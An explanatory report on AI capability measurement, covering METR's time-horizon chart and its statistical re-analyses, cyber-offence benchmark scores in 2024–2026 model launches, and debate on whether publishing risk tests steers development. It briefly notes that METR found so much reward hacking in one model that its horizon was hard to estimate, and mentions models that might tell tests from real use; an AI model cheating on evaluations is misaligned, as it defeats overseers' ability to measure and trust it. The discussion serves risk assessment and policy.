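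From June, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5, METR relied more on evidence other than the time horizon. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested how well Opus 5.5 could assess conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Like the time horizon, these tests inform judgements about risk but do not trigger a particular safeguard.

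### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published a new version of the chart with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it as evidence about how far AI could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they say in the full title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

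Doubling every 3.6 months is almost twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper. It is not clearly faster than the pace of recent years, however, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, and January's suite gave doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The suites differ, so the comparison is rough, but progress on tasks that a program can score seems to have continued at about the same fast pace.

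METR also tested judgement, which AI research requires and which is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tests. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the second, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

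Models are improving at this kind of work too. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can come close to METR's standard without being one its staff would want to use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Human graders are slower and less consistent than a program, and a scale with only a few levels cannot show whether ability is growing exponentially.

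Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted that benchmarks reflect real work, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. These tests also make the chart a better risk evaluation, because METR's greatest concern by then was AI that speeds up its own development, and a model that writes excellent code but cannot choose a worthwhile experiment would still need people for an important part of the research. The results on judgement are harder to publicise than a time horizon of "about a working week", because "borderline above the bar" means little to readers who do not know where the bar is.

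### What two statistical re-analyses leave standing

Nguyen and Fithian re-examined the January suite in October 2026. They accepted METR's tasks and human times and asked whether the logistic curve described the results well. Under METR's curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve that all the models shared, and tested its predictions on tasks left out of the fitting.

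Their curve predicted success better than a logistic baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

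The largest corrections affect models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The chart probably overstates the rise from GPT-4's few minutes to the hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in early 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate a model's horizon, so the steady growth over time is not built into the statistics. They also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates, and closer to them than their own corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general software ability than of the length of task a model can do. Their analysis is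 less reassuring about the future, because tasks longer than those in the January suite might include another range where human time is a poor predictor of difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) questioned METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a person who gives up after three hours shows that the task can take longer than that. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

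None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, so are its horizons, and correcting them would raise the line on the chart without making it steeper. At November's growth rate, an error of 2.3 times amounts to only about four months of progress. METR's figure for a single model is therefore much less certain than its figure for the trend, although the single-model figure is the one that makes news when a model comes out.

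An error that changes with task length could still alter the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the records needed to settle the question.

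## Cyber-offence tests in launch announcements, 2024 to 2026

Cyber-offence tests measure how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A high score is direct evidence of an ability that could cause serious harm, unlike a high score on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam. Developers have used three such suites, Cybench, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench, both to assess the danger from their models and to advertise them. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a cybersecurity model whose CyberGym score was slightly higher than that of Anthropic's rival model.

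### How each suite works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four recent competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. In each task, an agent types commands on a computer loaded with security tools and has to exploit one or more weaknesses to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The agent scores 1 for submitting the right flag and 0 otherwise. The paper measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

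*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws that Google's automatic testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. The attempt succeeds only if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent triggered the right flaw. The method resembles SWE-bench's, except that the agent supplies the test instead of the repair.

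Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so its scores are weak evidence about a model's ability to attack websites or company networks.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out a whole operation on a simulated network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the score as the share of runs in which the model completes the operation, with one attempt per run. Irregular built the suite because a model can be good at every separate step and still fail to combine them. It may lose track of what it has done, pursue an unproductive approach or be unable to recover from its own mistakes. Irregular acknowledges that simulations cannot match the complexity of real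 networks, and that the suite does not properly cover several AI agents working together.

The same score is therefore more worrying on CyScenarioBench than on the other two. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* points out that a real operation can take an expert weeks or months. Most Cybench tasks, by contrast, are self-contained puzzles that test a single skill.

### Why researchers and developers measured hacking skill

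Zhang and colleagues wanted policymakers and developers to know how capable hacking agents were becoming. A 2023 US executive order had named cybersecurity as a key AI risk and called for benchmarks to measure it. OpenAI and the UK's AISI already used capture-the-flag tasks for this purpose, but outsiders could not run their private task sets.

Zhang and colleagues published all their tasks and code, although they accepted that this might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They reasoned that the agents of 2024 were too weak to add much risk, that other researchers had already released similar code, and that regulators needed reproducible evidence.

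Agents tested by Wang and colleagues sometimes triggered unreported flaws while trying to reproduce known ones. This work and a separate search of 431 projects uncovered a total of 34 previously unknown flaws, which the researchers disclosed to the software's maintainers.

Irregular had the most specific risk in mind. It wanted to distinguish models that only speed up skilled attackers from models that let unskilled people carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. Some developers first reported CyScenarioBench scores in safety documents. Epoch AI found two scores of 0%, one for Gemini 3 Pro in a report under Google's safety framework and one for Muse Spark in Meta's safety report. These scores were reassuring as safety results but had no promotional value.

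Anthropic ran Cybench as part of the evaluations for its Responsible Scaling Policy, although the policy set no capability threshold for cybersecurity and tied no safeguard to a particular Cybench score. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that AI could help unskilled criminals attack large numbers of poorly protected targets, or let a state with few resources operate like the most advanced hacking groups. Anthropic used Cybench for general coverage and treated its own network challenges as the key indicators of catastrophic risk.

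### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-4o solved five (12.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The agents had only one attempt and 15 steps per task, so these scores may have understated what the models could do. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts and either web search or a fuller terminal, it solved one more task.

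The table shows scores for single attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested the first model on all 40 tasks, and Anthropic tested the others on 35 to 37 of them. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. *Cybench*, a summary of that model's system card, lists the corrected scores.

| Model | Original grading | Corrected grading |
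|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 100% |

Anthropic had called Cybench saturated in February, when it believed that Opus 4.6 had scored 93%. The corrected figures give Opus 4.6 a perfect score, so Mythos Preview only equalled it. The correction also raised Opus 4.5's score by 10 points, though a small change in the tasks may account for part of that. Anthropic's published scores therefore probably understated its models' hacking ability for several months.

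Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in each of ten attempts. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Cybench, then less than two years old, was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". It was considering whether to stop reporting capture-the-flag results, and thought that CyberGym and work on real software gave a better picture.

### Higher scores as good news for defenders

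Anthropic was already using cyber scores to promote its models in 2025. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) presents Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model security teams should start using. It solved 76.5% of Cybench tasks when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Anthropic highlighted the doubling as a sign of rapid progress.

This can be read as good news because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A company must find a flaw before it can repair it, and reproducing a reported flaw shows that the report is genuine. Anthropic had assigned a small research team to improve Claude's ability to find and repair flaws, and said it had avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws, said that Sonnet 4.5 had cut its agents' average processing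 time per report by 44%. That is more direct evidence of a benefit to defenders than a Cybench score, though it comes from a partner that Anthropic chose to quote.

Most of the published scores measured skills that are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws in CyberGym when Anthropic limited spending to $2 per flaw, as the public leaderboard did. With 30 attempts at each flaw and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%, at a cost of about $45 per flaw. Anthropic justified the second test by pointing out that real attackers can try many times.

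If the model had had an independent 28.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved almost all the tasks within 30 attempts at each. But a third remained unsolved, presumably because some tasks were far harder for it than others.

Anthropic also tested Sonnet 4.5 on patching CyberGym flaws, the skill that most clearly benefits defenders. Claude rated 15% of the patches as equivalent to the human ones. The true success rate could be higher, since a good patch may differ from the human one. Anthropic called this research preliminary.

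### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the members, and reports that Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. According to the same article, Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

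Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's main evidence for restricting access, however, was that with little human guidance the model had found previously unknown flaws in real software and had often turned them into working exploits. In outside tests, an early version was the first model to complete one of a set of private simulated network attacks from start to finish. The simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders, and the model failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

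Anthropic used the same results to argue both that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and that defenders urgently needed it. These arguments are compatible, because giving defenders a head start makes sense if attackers will soon have similar tools. Restricting access can also be good publicity, because it suggests that a model is unusually powerful. Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

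### The June 2026 contest over CyberGym

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. In the launch post, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" and included a chart of offensive cyber tests. VibeCodeHQ lists Mythos 5's score on CyberGym as 83.8%. Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on the same tests, though Anthropic did not try to get around the safeguards. Anthropic thus used the same risk evaluations to advertise both the ability of the restricted model and the safety of the public one.

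OpenAI had offered a limited preview of its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, since May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026), and launched the full version on June 22. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives the model's CyberGym score as 85.6%, the highest that OpenAI had measured for a single model. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put "state of the art performance on CyberGym" at the top of a post about the launch. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) mistakenly described CyberGym as an internal benchmark.

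The table combines Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview with the comparison that The Decoder published after OpenAI's announcement.

| Model | CyberGym |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |

OpenAI's lead over Mythos 5 was 1.8 points, or about 27 of the 1,507 tasks. If the two results were independent samples, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. The testing setup can matter more. Anthropic revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 67% to 74%, the figure Epoch AI lists. That revision changed a single model's score by almost four times OpenAI's lead.

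CyberGym scores also have little room left to rise. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, which would put the maximum score near 95%, and suspects that the real maximum is lower. It cites Anthropic's finding that leading models can cause some kind of crash on at least 95% of the tasks. Many of the remaining failures must therefore be cases where a model triggered the wrong flaw. The grader is right to reject these because they don't reproduce the intended flaw, but an attacker may not care which flaw works.

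GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over GPT-5.5 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had made the new model both more capable and less likely to refuse security work. The gain was much larger on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%. OpenAI also reported a rise from 63.1% to 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in complex software. The Decoder's table has no score for Mythos 5 on either test, so the comparison between the companies used only CyberGym.

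### How OpenAI presented its score

OpenAI addressed its announcement to defenders. It argued that powerful security tools should not belong to only a few organisations, and said its models had helped find flaws in Firefox, Safari and other widely used software. But it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders whose identity and work it had verified, and it monitored and limited their use. It recommended that most security teams use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with special access for security work. Like Anthropic, OpenAI advertised a high score as a benefit to defenders, but treated the ability it measured as a reason to limit who could use the model.

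The score OpenAI leads with does not match its argument. The announcement describes repairing flaws as the new bottleneck, because AI now finds them faster than people can fix them. But CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw and gives no credit for repairing it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), released that month by some of the same Berkeley researchers, uses 920 real flaws to test the whole process of finding a flaw, demonstrating it and writing a patch. A score on that test would fit OpenAI's argument better.

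Wang and colleagues note that the reports for two Chinese model families, Kimi and GLM, also include CyberGym scores. Both developers have released models that anyone can download. A developer can still use a high score to attract defenders to such a model, but it can't restrict access to keep the model from attackers.

### How the US government reacted

Anthropic and OpenAI received different treatment despite their similar CyberGym scores. By the time OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the US government had imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, and Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI, meanwhile, was expanding partnerships with governments and institutions abroad, including in Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan.

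Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* says that neither the White House nor OpenAI answered questions about the difference. It also mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration contributed to the controls. OpenAI said it had discussed its plans with the government and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. That alone doesn't explain the different treatment, since the centre had also tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic described its plans for Mythos 5 as a collaboration with the government.

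Mythos 5 may have been stronger, and so more dangerous, than its CyberGym score suggested, which could have justified different rules for the models. No public evidence shows that the government decided on that basis. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and made Fable 5 available again.

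### Epoch AI's combined cyber index

Epoch AI published a broader comparison on June 11, two days after the Mythos 5 launch. It combined about 15 benchmarks, including Cybench, CyberGym, CyScenarioBench and AISI's simulated networks, into a single index of cyber ability. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a way to control a system.

On this index, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend since early 2025 would have reached about 7 months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

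Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, partly because the first comparisons relied on nearly saturated tests such as CyberGym, where Mythos Preview led by only about a point. Newer tests with more room for scores to differ, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a larger gap. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to Glasswing members in April was much stronger.

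The index depends on some judgements about what a perfect model could score. For example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow an attacker to take full control in the default test, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% is about three-fifths of that maximum. Epoch AI reports that its results barely change for any maximum of 50% or more.

The evidence was weaker on whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding new flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill, so it looked at public records from 21 major organisations. The number of serious flaws they reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing had paid for a great deal of extra searching, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the new model. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the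 same budget.

Other assessments of Mythos Preview differed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been few flaws left to find. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms.

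Epoch AI's synthesis makes OpenAI's lead on CyberGym less impressive. CyberGym was one of the tests that had already failed to reveal a difference between the leading models, and it did not measure the skill in which Mythos Preview had improved most clearly.

### The cyber rows for Fable 5.2

By the November 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5.2, the two cybersecurity rows in Anthropic's launch table were CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery, and neither Cybench nor CyberGym was included. Anthropic had already moved towards harder tests. It named ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two tests based on real software in its summary of cyber results for Mythos 5.1.

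| Model tested | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | – |

In June, Epoch AI had listed CyScenarioBench scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 (VibeCodeHQ gives 38.7%), 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best score therefore doubled in five months on a test where Google's and Meta's models had recently scored zero. If the tasks stayed comparable, this is a serious increase in the ability to carry out a whole attack. The comparison with GPT-6 Cyber is less certain because, according to a footnote to the table, each laboratory's scores come from unique tasks.

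Opus 5.5 also did better on both tests than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so by November its ordinary product, with the safeguards removed, was better at hacking than a recent restricted one. CVE Rediscovery may soon have the same problem as Cybench, since Mythos 5.2 is within about 10 points of a perfect score.

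When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8, which scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench in June.

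## Whether publishing risk measurements steers what developers train for

CyberGym may have given OpenAI a reason to make GPT-5.5-Cyber better at security work than GPT-5.5. But security teams also wanted such a model, and OpenAI might have built it just as soon without a published test. Demand would then explain both why developers train for a skill and why they advertise their scores on it. A launch table full of risk evaluations is consistent with either explanation, so it can't show whether the tests steer development.

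Publishing a test of a dangerous ability could lead developers to build that ability sooner if such tests influence what they train for. If the tests have no such influence, keeping them secret would leave the public less informed without slowing development.

### Christiano's case for openness

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped start ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. In 2023 it was testing whether agents built from language models might become dangerous. Some people worried about AI risk feared that publishing the results would draw money and talent into building better agents. Christiano defended publication that year in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Anthropic had a similar concern, and said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

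ARC Evals was also cautious when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, leaving out transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano wanted it to share much more, including its tasks, results and observations about where agents succeed and fail.

Christiano accepted that publishing results could speed up AI. People who had underestimated a model might invest more after seeing its results, and a good account of an agent's failures could help researchers fix them. But the people advancing AI would learn the least, because they work with the models every day and already have a strong sense of what the models can do. Published results mainly inform outsiders, such as policymakers. Developers were also scaling up so fast that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so extra enthusiasm would speed up progress less and less.

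Some of the lost time might be regained later. If researchers make the easy improvements to agents now, nobody can make them later, when investment is higher. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, but was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. A day gained later is also more useful, because safety researchers can study more realistic systems and governments pay more attention.

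If r days are regained later for each day lost now, and a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net loss from one day of acceleration is 1 − rv days. With Christiano's guesses of r = 0.5 and v = 2, the net loss is zero.

On the other side, Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. A developer that underestimates its model may protect it poorly, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Overall, Christiano's wild guess was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

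### Objections to the 2023 argument

Christiano argued in part that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI because they worked in small steps that people could read and judge. A critic replied that the fastest way to build agents would be to train them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them harder to audit. The critic's forecast has held up better. METR (2026) noted in January that developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). METR has since found so much cheating in one model that it struggled to estimate the model's time horizon.

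The estimate of r is out of date too. Christiano explained in a footnote that r must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings everything forward by a day. It is positive only in neglected areas, where easy improvements remain. Agents may have been such an area in 2023, when companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models and far less in agents. By 2026 agents were a leading product. If r has fallen to zero, speeding up agents by a day now brings everything forward by a full day. But an industry that invests so heavily in agents may also respond less to a published result.

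The case for openness survives both objections, because Christiano's argument about informing outsiders doesn't require agents to be safe or neglected, though it does require outsiders to do something useful with the information. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked 47 experienced people working to reduce extreme risks from AI whether funding new measurements of language models would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 answered positively. A critic of the idea argued that nobody had a workable plan for responding when a test found dangerous abilities, and that the effort should go into hard limits on AI instead.

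Open Philanthropy reports that the British and American AI safety institutes ran Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology test, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. It had funded both tests through a November 2023 call for proposals. The institutes' use of the tests answers only part of the criticism, because it doesn't show that the results changed any decision.

Another commenter on Christiano's post worried more about rivalry than information, since laboratories might compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests to show that they had the most capable model. ARC Evals had made such comparisons harder by publishing only the number of agents that completed each task. The contest over CyberGym three years later closely resembled what the commenter had feared. Christiano's strongest argument doesn't address this problem, because a company may want to beat a rival's public score even if it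 learns nothing from it.

### The dispute over METR's time horizon

The worry about rivalry is most serious for METR's time horizon. A model with a long horizon can do a lot of work without help, and many of METR's tasks involve machine learning. If a developer trained a model hard to raise its horizon, the model might also become better at AI research and help build an even more capable successor. In the AXRP interview, David Rein said METR's main concern was this rapid, self-reinforcing progress. Training for a test of biological weapons knowledge would be dangerous in other ways, but it wouldn't speed up AI development.

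One forum commenter found the time horizon very helpful for forecasting but called it close to the last benchmark that laboratories should be optimising. The commenter granted that laboratories probably ran similar tests internally, but said that a prominent public measurement made it easy to compare companies.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied in 2026 that the project was clearly worthwhile. Companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and openly aimed for it, while most of the public did not know that it might be feasible within a few years. METR's chart could help inform them, and METR also used its findings to advise policymakers and companies writing safety frameworks. The researcher conceded that during a period of massive hype, nobody could draw attention to such a measure without creating some hype around it.

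The researcher also said that if the chart had mainly encouraged investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their agents more capable. Business customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and company roadmaps, leaked or public, would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. Chipmakers probably sped up their industry by planning for the next step in Moore's law, but the researcher thought a time horizon was much harder to plan around.

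This is a good approach because it relies on things people could observe. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 doesn't include a time horizon, which gives the researcher some support. But a company could train for METR's tasks without asking METR for advice or letting its roadmap leak.

These signs could also miss an effect on investors. *How to game the METR plot* reports a suspicion, based on many anecdotes, that the chart has influenced major investment decisions, but acknowledges that its author was never in the boardrooms. Christiano had expected most of the acceleration to come through attention and money. Investors who put more into AI because of the chart would speed up development even if no engineer set a horizon target.

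Another participant in the discussion wrote as an insider, using "we" for the leading laboratories. This person argued that outsiders exaggerate how much laboratories care about benchmarks, since the companies have hundreds of millions of users and an ordinary user doesn't know or care about the results. The participant said the laboratory had its own reasons to work on long tasks and AI research, and had been open about them, but "the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it".

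The commenter doesn't name an employer or job, so it is unclear whether they would know how the company chose its training goals. An employee would also have a reason to deny that the company trains for tests. Still, the account is consistent with how open OpenAI has been about the skills it was targeting in its Codex models.

### Whether developers would train for a harmful ability

In a discussion of faulty chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, one participant argued that people concerned about AI safety should not work on capability tests, because benchmarks had been a core method of improving AI for at least ten years. Another replied that decision-makers urgently need to know how close AI is to enabling bioterrorism or cybercrime. This participant doubted that AI researchers would optimize models for those abilities, but was much less confident of this for automated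 AI research.

The first participant found this partly reassuring but still worried about dishonest laboratories, and expected even fairly honest ones to train for chemistry and biology tasks that weren't specifically about misuse. The other agreed that a general exam like Humanity's Last Exam was much worse in this respect than a test of malicious use. They disagreed less than it had first appeared, since both thought that publishing a test was riskier when developers had a legitimate reason to want the ability it measured.

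That distinction is hard to apply in cybersecurity. No reputable company wants to advertise a model as good at crime, but many customers want one that finds flaws in their software, and attackers need the same skill. Anthropic had a team working on Claude's defensive security skills in 2025, and OpenAI then made a model specifically for security work. Developers have therefore worked directly on much of what the cyber tests measure.

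Automated AI research is harder still, because it has no obviously malicious part for a developer to leave out. An agent that can speed up a training run is useful to customers and even more useful to the company that built it, but it is also what worries METR. Open Philanthropy notes that developers have strong economic incentives to improve this ability, since it would accelerate their own work, yet it put AI research first in its 2025 list of abilities it wanted new tests for. A public test may add little to such a strong incentive, but if it does add something, the consequences could be worse than for any other ability.

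### How a test could improve models

A developer can train a model on a test's questions or on similar ones. It can also try several training methods and keep the one that scores best on the test. A participant in the Humanity's Last Exam discussion listed this second use separately from memorising questions, because it could lead researchers to better methods even if the model never trained on the test. A test could therefore steer development even if its makers kept the questions secret, as long as developers received their models' scores.

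Making a test can also produce better agents directly. An episode of The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads forum posts aloud, criticises Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants on these grounds. It cites a team whose flagship project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent for writing software. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had acknowledged in a webinar that researchers often have to build a capable agent to show what existing models can do. Nadeau expected most of the effort to go into measurement, and the funder excluded projects whose purpose was to build more capable agents. But other people can reuse an agent whatever its original purpose, which is a real drawback of publishing the code along with the results.

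### Evidence about developers' motives

METR chose software tasks partly because developers were already concentrating on software. In the AXRP interview, Rein called this the sketchiest of METR's reasons and agreed that it could make AI look more capable than it is in other areas. Because METR partly created the match between its tasks and developers' training, that match is also poor evidence that publishing the measurements steers training.

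Developers had plenty of commercial reasons to focus on software. Epoch AI calls the acceleration in AI revenue in 2026 astonishing. One possible explanation it considers is that coding agents became good enough for widespread use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It compares this with the launch of ChatGPT, which helped raise OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. With that much money at stake, companies would probably have trained hard for coding even without a public test.

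Without published tests, developers might have trained for somewhat different coding skills. The makers of Terminal-Bench say their test has helped drive progress in coding agents, though they have an interest in saying so. An engineer can't tell from demand for better coding whether to work on short repairs, command-line tasks or clean design. A respected test can settle that choice, and rivals who report the same test will tend to choose the same way.

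Purchases of training data could reveal more about developers' motives than public statements. *How to game the METR plot* describes how a developer could buy problems similar to METR's, but doesn't say that any developer did so to raise its score. In a January 2026 discussion on Transformer, a publication about AI, one participant claimed that leading laboratories were "aggressively fine-tuning" for several other time-horizon benchmarks. Such claims are hard to assess without knowing what the companies bought and when, and even then, a company that orders thousands of security exercises might be preparing for a test, a product or both.

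Launch announcements are better evidence that developers compete on risk benchmarks than that they plan training around them. OpenAI and Anthropic publicised their CyberGym scores after achieving them, which shows that they thought the results would impress people, but not that they chose training data to raise the scores. An internal target set before training began would be much stronger evidence that they did.

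### Observations that could separate the explanations

The two explanations lead to different predictions, although in practice both could be partly true.

| Observation | If publication steers developers | If demand is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after publication | Speeds up on the tested skill but not on similar skills | Stays on trend, or speeds up on similar skills too |
| Purchases of training data | Match the test's topics and begin after it appears | Match customers' work and often begin earlier |
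| A test falls out of use | Effort moves to whatever the next test measures | Effort on the same skill continues |
| A skill with no paying customers | Gets special training once a public test exists | Improves only as a by-product of other training |

The timing of progress on METR's chart gives no clear sign of steering. According to Rein, METR drew the first version in December 2024 using only that year's models, and already saw the time horizon doubling about every four months. It published the chart in March 2025. The time horizon grew about sixfold over the next nine months, according to METR's January 2026 note. That is about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6), or one every 3.5 months. The November 2026 doubling time was 3.6 months.

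Progress may have been slightly faster after publication, but the measurements are too imprecise to tell. The low end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of roughly eight months from the best horizon of March 2025, while the high end implies roughly two months. Nobody knows what the trend would have been without the chart, and growth might have slowed in 2025 if developers hadn't had a public measure to compete on.

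Progress on other skills points more towards a common cause. In the AXRP interview, Rein recalled that METR had found similar doubling times for question-answering tests and for operating a computer through its screen, though self-driving seemed to improve more slowly. METR's chart can hardly explain similar growth in skills it didn't measure. Rein sees the trend as something like an economic pattern, produced by companies competing to train better models and investing more and more in them. But the other skills had public tests of their own, so the comparison can't rule out a wider effect of benchmarks.

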